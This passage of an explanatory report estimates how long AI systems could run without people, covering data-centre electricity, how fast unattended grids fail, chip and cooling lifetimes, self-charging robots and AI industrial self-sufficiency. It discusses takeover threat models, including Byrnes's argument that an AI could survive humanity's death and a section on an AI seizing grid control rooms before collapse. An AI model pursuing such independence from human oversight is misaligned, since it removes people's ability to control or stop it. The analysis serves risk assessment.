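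The software may also improve suddenly for many robots at once, whereas better fingers have to be built and fitted to each robot. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects general language models to operate robots as they now operate computers. He says they are still far behind systems built for a particular robot, and that delays and unreliability remain problems. But the models run in data centres, so a better one could take control of any connected robot whose owner allowed it, using the cameras and motors the robot already has.

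## How long would AI systems keep running if people stopped supplying power?

How long an AI system would keep running depends heavily on how much computing it needs. A language model that steers a robot from a data centre stops when the data centre loses electricity. If everyone stopped work at once, most data centres would probably lose grid power within three days and use up their backup diesel within another three. An AI small enough to run on a few solar panels might keep going for years.

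### How much electricity AI uses

An Nvidia Blackwell accelerator draws 1,000 to 1,400 watts, depending on the version, about as much as a small electric heater. A rack of 72 draws about 120 kilowatts, and racks are getting denser. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, whose computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego.

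A human brain runs on about 20 watts:

| | Power | Brains that could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1,000–1,400 watts | 50–70 |
| One rack of 72 | 120 kilowatts | 6,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts | 52 million |
| All data centres, average for 2025 | 55 gigawatts | 2.8 billion |

The last column is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how many accelerators it would take to do everything a brain does. One accelerator can also answer many people at once. The 20-watt figure for the brain excludes the rest of the body and the energy used to grow, transport and cook food. A company can also copy a trained model, whereas each new person has to learn everything again, and a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over its first 20 years.

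Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the IEA expects them to use roughly 950, or about 3%, in 2030. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA*, a secondhand report, puts their use in 2030 at about 465 terawatt-hours. If that is right, they used about 155 in 2025, about a third of all data centre use.

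Simple questions account for little of this electricity use. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional web search with a short AI text reply would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Making videos, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request.

### From the gas pipeline to the chip

When a data centre's electricity comes from a gas-fired plant, compressors push gas through a pipeline to a turbine, which spins a generator, and the current reaches the data centre through the grid and its transformers. If the grid supply fails, batteries provide power until the diesel generators start. Power supplies convert the current to the low voltage that chips use, and pumps circulate a liquid that carries the heat away. Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel, but most of the other steps are the same.

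People work at every stage:

| Stage | Every few hours or days | Every few months | Every year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Push coal onto conveyors, control pipeline pressure | Arrange deliveries, inspect pipelines | Drill gas wells, refuel reactors |
| Power plant | Answer alarms, adjust output | Test safety equipment, change filters | Overhaul turbines |
| Grid | Balance supply and demand, reroute power | Inspect lines, cut back trees | Replace worn switches and cables |
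| Transformers | Watch for overheating | Check for leaks | Test the insulating oil, replace failed units |
| Batteries and diesel | Respond to faults | Run the generators as a test | Replace batteries and old fuel |
| Cooling | Respond to leaks and failed pumps | Treat the water, clean filters | Replace pumps and chillers |
| Chips | Check faults that software can't clear | Swap failed parts | Install new models |

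Balancing the grid is the most urgent job, because power lines store almost no energy. Generators in North America turn in step at a frequency of 60 hertz, and they slow down when demand exceeds supply. If nothing responds, the frequency f initially changes at a rate of

df/dt = −f₀ΔP / 2H

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a fraction of the running generators' capacity, and H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. If H is 4 seconds, a 5% shortfall lowers the frequency by almost 0.4 hertz in the first second.

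Automatic controls react within seconds. They open valves at power plants and, if that isn't enough, cut off blocks of customers. Control-room staff then have to start other plants and reroute power before the next fault.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze power plants just as people turned up their heating. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) explains that the state could not generate enough power, so operators had to disconnect customers. The federal inquiry found that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, power plants would have started to disconnect automatically, which could have brought down the whole grid.

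### When would the grid fail?

In this scenario, every worker goes home at the same moment and stays there, while the equipment remains intact and households keep using electricity. No operator has tested this on a national grid, and US regulations require a licensed operator at a reactor's controls at all times. Official documents therefore list fuel stocks and staffing rules, but no measured time to failure.

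The most detailed estimate comes from an engineer with long experience of power-plant control rooms, SDStaff Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a reply to a reader's question about a horror film. The table combines Una's figures with common design practice for data centres:

| Supply | Time without people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 12–18 hours, though output may fall after 2–4 | Una's experience |
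| Gas plant that also uses steam | A day or two | Una's estimate |
| Simple gas turbine | Up to about three days | Una worked at one that ran this way; pipeline pressure may fail sooner |
| Nuclear plant | A few days to a week | Two operators' guesses, reported by Una |
| Hydroelectric plant | Days or weeks | Una's estimate |
| Most wind and solar farms | Until the grid fails | Inference, because most need a grid to connect to |
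| Data-centre batteries | 5–15 minutes | Common design |
| Data-centre diesel | 12–72 hours | The Uptime Institute's design standard requires 12; many operators keep more |

Coal plants would not run long without people, because someone has to push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor and respond to a serious alarm every one to three hours. The nuclear and hydroelectric figures overstate how long those plants would help, since a reactor normally shuts down when it loses its grid connection.

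Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. Coal's share of US electricity has since fallen from 51% to about a sixth, and gas plants, which run better unattended, have replaced much of it. Control systems have also improved, so the 24-hour estimate may be too short.

The first evening would be a dangerous time for the grid. As the sun sets, solar output falls while people switch on lights and cookers, and operators normally have to bring more plants into service. Without operators, most large grids would probably keep running for several hours to three days. A small grid fed mainly by dams could last for weeks, though both figures are inferences.

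Once a grid starts to fail, it can collapse very fast. In the blackout of August 2003, 265 North American power plants shut down within hours. Una notes that quick action by staff preserved an island of supply in western New York, which later helped restart the rest of the grid. In April 2025, Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in roughly five seconds. Both grids had fully staffed control rooms, so these cases are better evidence of how quickly a failure spreads than of how soon one would begin without staff.

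Data centres can make the grid less stable. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time, according to the body that sets North America's grid reliability standards. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts too much power, and operators had to bring the voltage back down.

#### What if an AI ran the control rooms?

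An AI with access to the control systems could respond to alarms and adjust output without a body. Una's estimates for a slower disaster, in which staff have time to prepare, suggest how much this might help. The staff would cut off whole districts, split the grid into islands, and disable alarms that might shut down a plant unnecessarily. Nuclear plants could then run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling. Coal plants have enough fuel on site for 45 to 60 days, or six months at reduced output, but would still need machines to move it. Hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part failed.

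The AI would have to take over before the collapse or very soon after it, because remote switches at substations depend on batteries that typically last about eight hours. Once the batteries run out, somebody has to go to the substation.

A damaged grid would take much longer to restore. According to the forum post *Solar Storms*, manufacturers need two to four years to build a large power transformer because they design each one for its place in the grid and for the bridges and tunnels on its delivery route. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists transformers and gas turbines among the equipment whose years-long delivery times are delaying new data centres.

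### Batteries, diesel and private power plants

Storing enough diesel for a long blackout would be difficult at a large AI site. A good generator produces about 3.7 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so New Carlisle's computers alone would need about 6.7 million litres a day, enough to fill more than 200 road tankers.

Batteries will not be able to replace the lost power supply soon. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, but mainly to smooth demand, because the power drawn by an AI data centre's servers can change by more than half the centre's rated capacity within a second. A one-gigawatt battery that lasts four hours would not keep the New Carlisle data centre running overnight.

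Some US data centre developers are building their own gas-fired plants because grid connections take so long. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these by 2030, mostly in the United States. To make a plant reliable, the developer must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. Such a plant would keep running if the grid failed, but Una's experts thought most pipelines would hold their pressure for only one to three days without people. Some pipeline equipment also runs on grid electricity. In Texas in 2021, power cuts shut down gas facilities that were supplying power plants.

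An AI could make its fuel last longer by switching off most of its chips. A site with enough diesel for 48 hours at full load could in principle run 1% of that load for 200 days. It would need a generator small enough to run efficiently at that level, and diesel engines need an oil change every few hundred hours. A site with dozens of generators could postpone the oil changes by using the generators in turn. If the AI could run on a few hundred chips, those chips might therefore outlast the rest of the data centre by months.

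### How long would the hardware last?

If the power stayed on but nobody entered the building, hardware faults would still interrupt AI systems. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72.

If each of those 220 faults had destroyed one accelerator, the annual failure rate would be

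λ = (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

At a constant failure rate λ, the number still working after t years is N(t) = N₀e^(−λt), where N₀ is the starting number. That leaves about 40% after ten years and 16% after twenty.

This rate is probably too high for permanent failures, because a restart clears many faults, though it could be too low for old chips, which wear out. Training is also unusually fragile because all the chips work in step, so one fault can stop them all. When a model is answering separate questions, a fault normally affects only one server or a small group. Meta's software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work, but people were still there to replace broken machines.

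In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed data centre off Orkney, in Scotland, to test how servers would fare with nobody there to repair them. When it raised the data centre about two years later, six of the 855 servers had failed. That was about one-eighth the rate of a similar group on land, where eight of 135 failed. Microsoft suspected that the underwater servers did better because the container held dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and because nobody was inside to bump the equipment.

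If the same improvement applied to Meta's accelerators, about 80% would survive for twenty years. That estimate is too optimistic for an ordinary AI data centre. Microsoft's racks drew about 20 kilowatts each, a sixth of what a Blackwell rack draws, and the sea cooled them. Microsoft had also designed the whole container to run without repairs.

Cooling would probably fail long before the chips ran out. According to the IEA, each rack in an AI data centre gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, so a failed pump can force a row of racks to shut down within minutes. Leaks, clogged filters and worn pumps might end full operation within weeks or months, though scattered servers might keep working for years. No published test covers this case, so the estimates of weeks to years are guesses.

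### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that almost as soon as human-level AI exists, some AI could survive indefinitely without people. He thinks a future AI would not need a data centre. He is responding to the common reassurance that an AI with long-term goals wouldn't wipe out humanity because nobody would be left to run the grid and the chip factories.

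A commenter on the post objected that chips, solar panels and robots depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The commenter argued that grids would collapse within days and that the AI would have no power after two weeks at most.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, but an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on one chip, connected to a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each new pair runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair each other. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks, given that solar cells can work for 30 years and GPUs reportedly last for decades. He accepted that the AI would need a long time to learn to make new chips, but thought it would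 have that time.

The two sides were assuming very different computing needs. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach this level. He expects a new kind of AI that works more like a brain, and guesses that a single gaming GPU could run it at human speed. He defends this in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, starting from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how many signals cross the connections in a human brain each second:

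(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections) × (0.1 to 1 signals per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵

Byrnes narrows the range to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations per second and treats 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper limit on what an AI would need. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³. One reader of Byrnes's post accepted 10¹⁴ as an estimate for the brain but objected that GPUs run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. The objection is serious because a GPU spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, which a count of operations leaves out.

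The commenter who brought up the grid thought the first AI capable of transforming the world would need far more computing than Byrnes expected, and had pictured it running on grid power. After Byrnes pointed out that his panel was not connected to the grid, the commenter agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

Byrnes's figures need some adjustment. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, while a 400-watt household panel averages about 70 watts over a year, so running the chip continuously would take six or seven panels and a large battery. Many home systems also shut down when the grid fails. Byrnes acknowledges this and thinks a good engineer could work around it with car batteries and widely available parts, which seems right.

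Even a current model might not need a power grid. Ten H100s, the fewest that can hold DeepSeek's largest model, use about 14 kilowatts. Around 200 household solar panels, which would fit on a supermarket roof, could supply that on average over a year, though winter would require more panels or long pauses. The commenter's timetable therefore applies to an AI that needs a whole data centre or has no power supply of its own when the grid goes down.

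The robots are a bigger problem than the electricity. Byrnes expects his AI to learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person can. Current models are far from able to do this, and today's robots often need a person to rescue them. In the thought experiment, each of the two robots has only the other to rescue it, and if both break down before they have built a third, nothing can repair them.

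## Can machines gather their own energy?

The robots in Byrnes's thought experiment would run on solar panels that people had made and left behind. They would have energy autonomy, meaning that they could obtain the energy they needed without a person's help at the time, but only for as long as they could find working panels. A machine that supplies itself with energy could be doing any of three jobs:

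- recharging, which means returning to a charger that people built and keep supplied with power;
- collecting energy from its surroundings, such as sunlight or waves, with equipment that people made;
- building the panels, batteries and other equipment that collect and store the energy.

Robots have recharged themselves since the 1960s, and some machines have run for years on energy they collected. Building the equipment is a much larger problem, because it takes mines and factories.

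### The tortoise and its hutch

In the late 1940s W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie, which he described as tortoises. Each had a photocell for an eye, a shell that closed a switch when it hit something, two motors, and a control circuit with only two vacuum tubes. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, explains how Walter meant them to recharge:

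1. With a full battery, a tortoise drove towards moderate light and turned away from bright light.
2. Its hutch held a charger and a 20-watt lamp, which was bright enough to turn a fully charged tortoise away.
3. As the battery ran down, the circuit amplified the photocell's signal less. The lamp no longer triggered the turn, so the tortoise drove in.
4. The charger switched off the motors until the battery was full. The lamp then repelled the tortoise again, and it left.

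The design is clever because it needs no separate battery gauge. But Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked, although IEEE Spectrum repeats the usual account that the tortoises recharged this way. In a BBC film from 1950, Elsie heads straight for the hutch, and Holland thinks somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering so that she would. The lamp later set fire to the hutch, and Walter never fitted a charger to the replacement. He admitted that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside".

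Photographs show Elsie finding the way into the hutch, so only the behavior that depended on the state of the battery is in doubt. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have reproduced that behavior, though finer adjustment and the right lighting might be enough.

The Johns Hopkins Beast, a mobile robot built in the 1960s, could recharge itself. It roamed the corridors of a laboratory in Maryland, felt along the wall with switches on an arm until it found a socket, and pushed in two prongs. It was controlled by dozens of transistors rather than a computer. Robot vacuum cleaners now return to their chargers in millions of homes. Recharging evidently takes very little intelligence if the charger has a standard form and people keep it switched on.

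### Humanoids that change their own batteries

Humanoid robots need to recharge often. In July 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH defended one of its models by saying that full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours on a charge (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). A robot that then charges for an hour or two loses much of the working day, so several makers have looked for ways to shorten the stop.

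*China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries* (Ngo, 2025) describes a July 2025 video in which UBTECH's Walker S2 walks to a station, takes a spent battery out of its body, puts it in a charging dock and inserts a fresh one. The robot has two batteries, so it can stay on while it replaces one. UBTECH says the robot completes the swap within three minutes and chooses between swapping and charging according to the priority of its tasks.

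Boston Dynamics, an American company owned mostly by Hyundai, announced a similar ability for its Atlas robot in January 2026. *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), the company's sales sheet, lists a battery life of four hours in normal work and two hours with heavy lifting, a swap time of three minutes, and a charging time of an hour and a half. Since a battery charges faster than even heavy work drains it, one spare set should be enough to keep an Atlas going.

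Agility Robotics, another American company, plans to charge its robot faster instead. Its existing Digit robot docks itself at a charging station and works for two minutes per minute of charging. Agility Robotics says that Digit 5 will work for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging. If nothing else interrupted them, the robots could work for this long each day:

| Robot | Work, then pause | Hours of work in 24 |
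|---|---|---|
| Atlas, normal work | 4 hours, then 3 minutes | 23.7 |
| Atlas, heavy lifting | 2 hours, then 3 minutes | 23.4 |
| Digit 4 | 2 minutes for each minute of charging | 16 |
| Digit 5 (planned) | 90 minutes, then 9 minutes | 21.8 |

These are upper limits, because they leave out the walk to the station and every kind of breakdown.

#### How much of this is routine?

Robot vacuums routinely return to their docks to recharge, but battery swapping by humanoid robots is much less established. UBTECH says it began delivering its battery-swapping humanoid, the Walker S2, in large numbers in late 2025, with orders worth more than 800 million yuan. But MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says the company's partnerships with tech giants have so far been limited to pilots and concept testing. Airbus, which agreed in 2026 to buy some of the robots, describes its project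 as early concept testing.

Atlas is at a similar stage. In August, *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Can Change Its Own Battery* (Gonzales, 2026) presented the battery swap as a way to reduce downtime in industrial work. The first deployments, at Hyundai and Google DeepMind, were due this year, but according to Báo Lâm Đồng's *Robot Atlas của Boston Dynamics có thể tự thay pin*, the robot is not expected on Hyundai's production line in Georgia until 2028. Neither UBTECH nor Boston Dynamics reports how many swaps its robots have completed without help or how often a swap fails. Those figures would be the best evidence that the robots can do this unattended.

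Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation for Digit, so docking has probably been used more than swapping. However, Agility lists the Digit 5 figures among its forward-looking statements, and early access to the robot starts in the first half of 2027. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, il robot umanoide lavora 90 minuti con 9 di ricarica* notes that the figures are targets and that the announcement doesn't give the battery's capacity or how many charges it will last.

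The missing figure for how many charges Digit 5's battery can withstand matters because a robot on a 99-minute cycle charges 14 or 15 times a day, or about 5,300 times a year. Many ordinary lithium-ion batteries lose a substantial part of their capacity after one to three thousand full charges, so Digit 5 would wear one out within months. It needs a battery that lasts for many more charges, and its supplier, Nyobolt, promises exceptional cycle life.

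The Walker S2 replaces only the person who would have changed its battery, so UBTECH overstates its independence by describing it as a step towards "self-sustaining" production (China Daily, 2025). Atlas still depends on spare batteries, prepared stations and regular maintenance, according to Infobae. Boston Dynamics advertises that the charging system fits the customer's existing infrastructure, so the electricity comes from the same grid that supplies the rest of the building. Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, expected people to keep managing and maintaining the machines, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. In a blackout, an Atlas could keep changing batteries only until it had used up the charged ones.

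### Living on sun, waves and flies

Walter once imagined a tortoise for the tropics, with a shell made of photoelectric cells. It would look for open ground and charge itself in the sun, then collect dew at night to top up the water in its batteries. Engineers have since built many machines that collect their own energy, though none of them drinks dew:

| Machine | Energy source | Power available | Computing | How long it ran, and what ended the run |
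|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, a Mars rover | Sunlight | About 36 watts on average when new | A 20-megahertz processor | 14 years; a dust storm |
| Ingenuity, a Mars helicopter | Sunlight | A few watts on average | A smartphone chip | Nearly three years; a damaged rotor |
| Solar Impulse 2, a piloted aircraft | Sunlight | 66 kilowatts at best | Flight instruments and an autopilot | Almost five days from Japan to Hawaii; it arrived, with overheated batteries |
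| Papa Mau, a Wave Glider | Waves for movement, sunlight for electronics | Under 100 watts of solar power at best | Navigation, sensors and a satellite link | About a year from San Francisco to Australia; it arrived |
| EcoBot-II, a small robot | Dead flies | Milliwatts or less | A simple circuit that steered towards light and reported the temperature | About 12 days on eight flies; it needed more |

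NASA designed the Opportunity rover to last 90 Martian days, but it lasted far longer, partly because the wind kept blowing dust off its solar panels. In June 2018 a dust storm covered the planet and darkened the sky, and within days the panels' output fell from several hundred watt-hours a day to 22. The rover never contacted Earth again. A machine that runs on collected energy has to survive the worst few weeks, however much it collects on average. NASA avoided this problem with the Perseverance rover, whose drives Claude planned, by giving it a plutonium generator of about 110 watts, so it runs on fuel brought from Earth and collects no energy of its own.

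Solar aircraft have to store enough energy by day to stay up all night. Airbus's Zephyr, an unpiloted aircraft with a 25-metre wingspan that weighs only about 75 kilograms, stayed in the air for 64 days in 2022 before it came down unexpectedly in Arizona. Another Zephyr flew for 67 days in 2025. These aircraft use nearly all the energy they collect to fly.

A Wave Glider gets most of its energy directly from waves, without converting it to electricity first. It has a float on the surface, connected by a cable to a rack of small wings several metres below. As a wave lifts the float, the cable pulls the wings up through calmer water, and they tilt so that the water pushes them forwards. When the float drops, the wings tilt the other way and the water pushes them forwards again. The solar panels only have to power the electronics.

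The sea can also supply very small amounts of electricity directly. In 2009 NASA and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography launched a float off Hawaii that drew power from the temperature difference between surface and deep water. Wax inside the float melted and expanded in warm water, and the pressure drove a small generator. Each dive produced about 1.7 watt-hours. At three dives a day, the float averaged 0.2 watts, enough to run its pump, instruments and radio.

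In 2004, a team in Bristol built EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbial fuel cells. In these cells, bacteria break down food and release electrons, which flow through a circuit to an electrode exposed to air. The current was so weak that the robot had to store charge for minutes before it could move a few centimetres. A successor, EcoBot-III, could take in liquid food and get rid of the waste, and it kept itself going for seven days. Both robots needed people to put food within reach. Microbial power has worked better for machines that stay still, such as a US Naval Research Laboratory weather buoy that used about 18 milliwatts, all from bacteria in the mud below it.

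Most of these runs ended because of ordinary mechanical problems or too little energy. People also chose the destinations, and none of the machines did anything like the computing a large language model does.

### How many square metres does a machine need?

The area of solar panel a machine needs is its average power divided by the panel's average output per square metre:

A = P / p

A solar panel in a sunny place produces roughly 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. A good panel produces about 220 watts per square metre in the strong sunlight that manufacturers use for ratings, but night, cloud and the low sun of morning and evening reduce the average to between a tenth and a quarter of that. The household panel in Byrnes's thought experiment averages about 70 watts from slightly less than two square metres, or about 36 watts per square metre.

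Take a robot that draws 500 watts. That is plausible for a humanoid, though Boston Dynamics' sales sheet doesn't state what Atlas uses. If the 90-minute charge comes from an ordinary American socket, which supplies about 1.8 kilowatts at most, the battery gets at most 2.7 kilowatt-hours, and four hours of work uses less than 700 watts on average. A 500-watt robot needs

500 / 40 = 12.5 square metres

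which is about the size of a parking space. A data centre that draws 946 megawatts, slightly less than the one at New Carlisle, needs

946,000,000 / 40 ≈ 24 million square metres

or 24 square kilometres. Rows of panels need gaps so that they don't shade each other, so the solar farm would cover about 60 square kilometres, roughly the area of Manhattan.

Location can change these figures by more than a factor of two. The yields here are approximate ones for fixed panels that face the best direction:

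| Place | Average output per square metre | Panels for 500 watts | Panels for 946 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England | 24 watts | 21 m² | 40 km² |
| Southern Spain | 41 watts | 12 m² | 23 km² |
| Arizona | 45 watts | 11 m² | 21 km² |
| Atacama Desert, Chile | 56 watts | 9 m² | 17 km² |
| Southern England, December only | 9 watts | 56 m² | 105 km² |

The assumed 40 watts is therefore fair for southern Spain, slightly low for Arizona and much too high for England. The December row matters most for a machine that has to run all year with no other power source.

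Batteries then have to supply power at night. If the panels produce little for 16 hours, the robot needs 8 kilowatt-hours of storage and the data centre needs about 15 gigawatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the robot's battery would weigh 40 kilograms, nearly half as much as Atlas. To run through three dark winter days, the robot would need 180 kilograms of batteries, twice its own weight.

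Solar panels produce far more in orbit, where there are no clouds and a satellite on the right path is almost never in shadow. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a panel that converts 22% of it produces about 300 watts per square metre almost continuously. The 946-megawatt data centre would need about 3 square kilometres of panels and far less storage than on the ground. In November 2025 Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 into orbit on a small satellite and later ran a small language model on it, using energy collected by the satellite. But the satellite can't replace a failed part, and it has to get rid of all its heat by radiation, which requires large surfaces in addition to the panels.

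### Why large models can't carry their own supply

Small machines are easier to run on solar power because panel area depends on surface, while weight depends on volume. Doubling a robot's length, width and height gives it four times the surface for panels but eight times the weight, and the power it needs to move grows roughly with its weight. An aircraft can offset this up to a point by being almost all wing. Solar Impulse 2, which carried one person, had a wider wingspan than a Boeing 747 and 270 square metres of solar cells.

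Humanoid robots are the wrong shape for carrying solar panels. Half a square metre of panel facing the sun would average about 20 watts, enough to run a 500-watt robot for just under an hour a day. The robot would do much better to leave the panels on a roof and return to charge. It would then recharge in the way Walter intended, at a station that collects its own energy. People already install solar chargers, so this needs no new invention. A robot with such a station could keep working through a blackout until a part failed.

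Running a large model takes more energy than moving the machine that carries it. One Blackwell accelerator needs 25 to 35 square metres of solar panels. A rack of 72 needs about 3,000 square metres, though it takes up less than one square metre of floor. Ten H100s running DeepSeek's largest model draw 14 kilowatts, which requires 350 square metres of panels. That is about all the power the solar aircraft Solar Impulse 2 could collect on average from its wings, which would leave nothing for the propellers.

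A machine could partly overcome this problem by running only some of the time, as EcoBot-II did. With 12.5 square metres of panels, about the size of a parking space, and a battery of about 12 kilowatt-hours, those ten H100s could run for about 50 minutes a day. The AI would think as well as before but get less than a twentieth as much done, and it would still have to carry the chips, battery and panels.

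Nothing in physics requires an intelligent machine to use so much power. Half a square metre of solar panel could supply the 20 watts that a human brain needs. A language model with a few billion parameters already runs on a laptop that draws perhaps 50 watts, which would take a little over a square metre. If Byrnes is right about gaming GPUs, a human-level AI would need about 11 square metres. So the claim that large models can't travel with their power supply applies to current models on current chips, and more efficient ones would weaken it.

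Developers usually avoid powering the model from the robot by running it in a data centre. The robot then needs a few watts to send camera images and receive commands by radio, while the data centre supplies the thousands of watts the model uses. If the ten H100s could also be shared by a hundred robots at once, each robot's share would be 140 watts, less than a third of what a humanoid's body uses.

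Remote computing doesn't reduce the energy the model needs, and it requires the robot to stay in contact. Satellites can reach a Wave Glider in the middle of the Pacific, but because of the radio delay, a Mars rover must use its onboard computer to avoid rocks. A robot on Earth can also use a small onboard network to control its legs while a language model in a data centre does the planning.

The split also changes what a power cut does. If the data centre lost power, a solar-powered robot with an onboard controller could still walk, keep its balance and return to its charger. It would have plenty of energy but receive no new instructions, and a thousand robots that relied on the same data centre would all stop receiving them at the same moment.

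## Could AI systems maintain and rebuild the industry they run on?

A robot with its own solar charger can work until a part breaks, and then it depends on whoever makes the part. To do without people, AI systems would have to run the industries that make chips, robots and solar panels, and produce everything those industries buy. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that an AI population is self-sufficient if, with its chips, factories, power supply and robots, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died.

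Byrnes's AI, which scavenges chips and solar panels from empty houses, would meet this definition only if it learned to make new ones before the old ones wore out. Whether an AI meets the definition also depends on what people have already built. If people still ran the power stations by hand, even a very capable AI might lose its electricity before it could build robots to take over.

According to Cotra, the AI systems would have to:

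- maintain, repair and eventually replace their chips, buildings and power supply;
- mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, and etch them into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using light;
- build data centres and new power stations;
- make and operate the robots that do the physical work;
- find substitutes when materials run short, and protect themselves from hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

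*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that self-sustaining AI would need, and adds less obvious needs such as diagnosing faults, stocking spare parts, and keeping out weather and animals. Yamakawa then asked chatbots how hard each technology would be to achieve, and concluded that full independence without human help would probably take more than a century. That figure deserves little weight, because two runs of the same chatbot disagreed about whether human help would make the job easier or harder, and Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions much.

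### What machines already do

Chip plants, mines and power stations are far more automated than most workplaces, but they all still need people:

| Industry | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plants | Carry wafers between machines on overhead rails, schedule and run the processing steps | Repair and adjust the machines, trace defects, install equipment |
| Mines | Drive trucks, trains and drills at some large sites | Service the vehicles, replace tyres and conveyor belts, handle explosives |
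| Power stations | Adjust output automatically; many wind, solar and hydroelectric sites run with nobody there | Inspect, repair and overhaul the equipment; operate nuclear reactors |

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. A gas-fired power station may need only a few dozen staff, while an American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800. Automation has replaced drivers and carriers much more than it has replaced repair workers. At Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia, driverless trucks and trains carry the ore while staff watch from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics still work at the mines.

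In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra suggests measuring automation by what would happen if the people left. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce something, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Tractors have multiplied harvests, but they would sit idle without farm workers, so farming has not reached even adequacy. The chip industry hasn't either. A plant might process wafers for a while without staff, but it would stop once enough faults had built up.

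### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and she writes in her newsletter that it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

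Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's intelligence than these numbers suggest. Cotra recalls Lee writing that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. They disagree mostly about robots, factories and how quickly industry changes.

#### Are the bodies good enough?

Cotra suspects that software is the main reason today's humanoids are not very useful, while Lee thinks that their hands and balance also fall well short of a person's. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) supports Cotra's view with examples of people working with crude hardware. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

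These examples show that a skilled controller can do a lot with simple hands, but not that simple hands are enough for every job in a supply chain. Someone with a prosthesis often has a healthy hand too and can ask a colleague for help. Lee suggests redesigning machines with bigger knobs to get around this problem. The evidence on this point mostly favours Cotra. When people and language models controlled the same robot in the butter-delivery tests, people did far better, so the models had not reached the limits of the robot's body.

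#### Can a robot repay the work that goes into it?

Durability is a better argument for Lee. He imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, and says it would never be economically viable. The same problem could stop robots from sustaining themselves. Suppose a new robot takes H hours of robot labour to make, counting its share of the mining, chip-making and transport. If a robot works for T hours over its life, and R of those hours go into repairing robots, the population can maintain its numbers only if

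T − R > H

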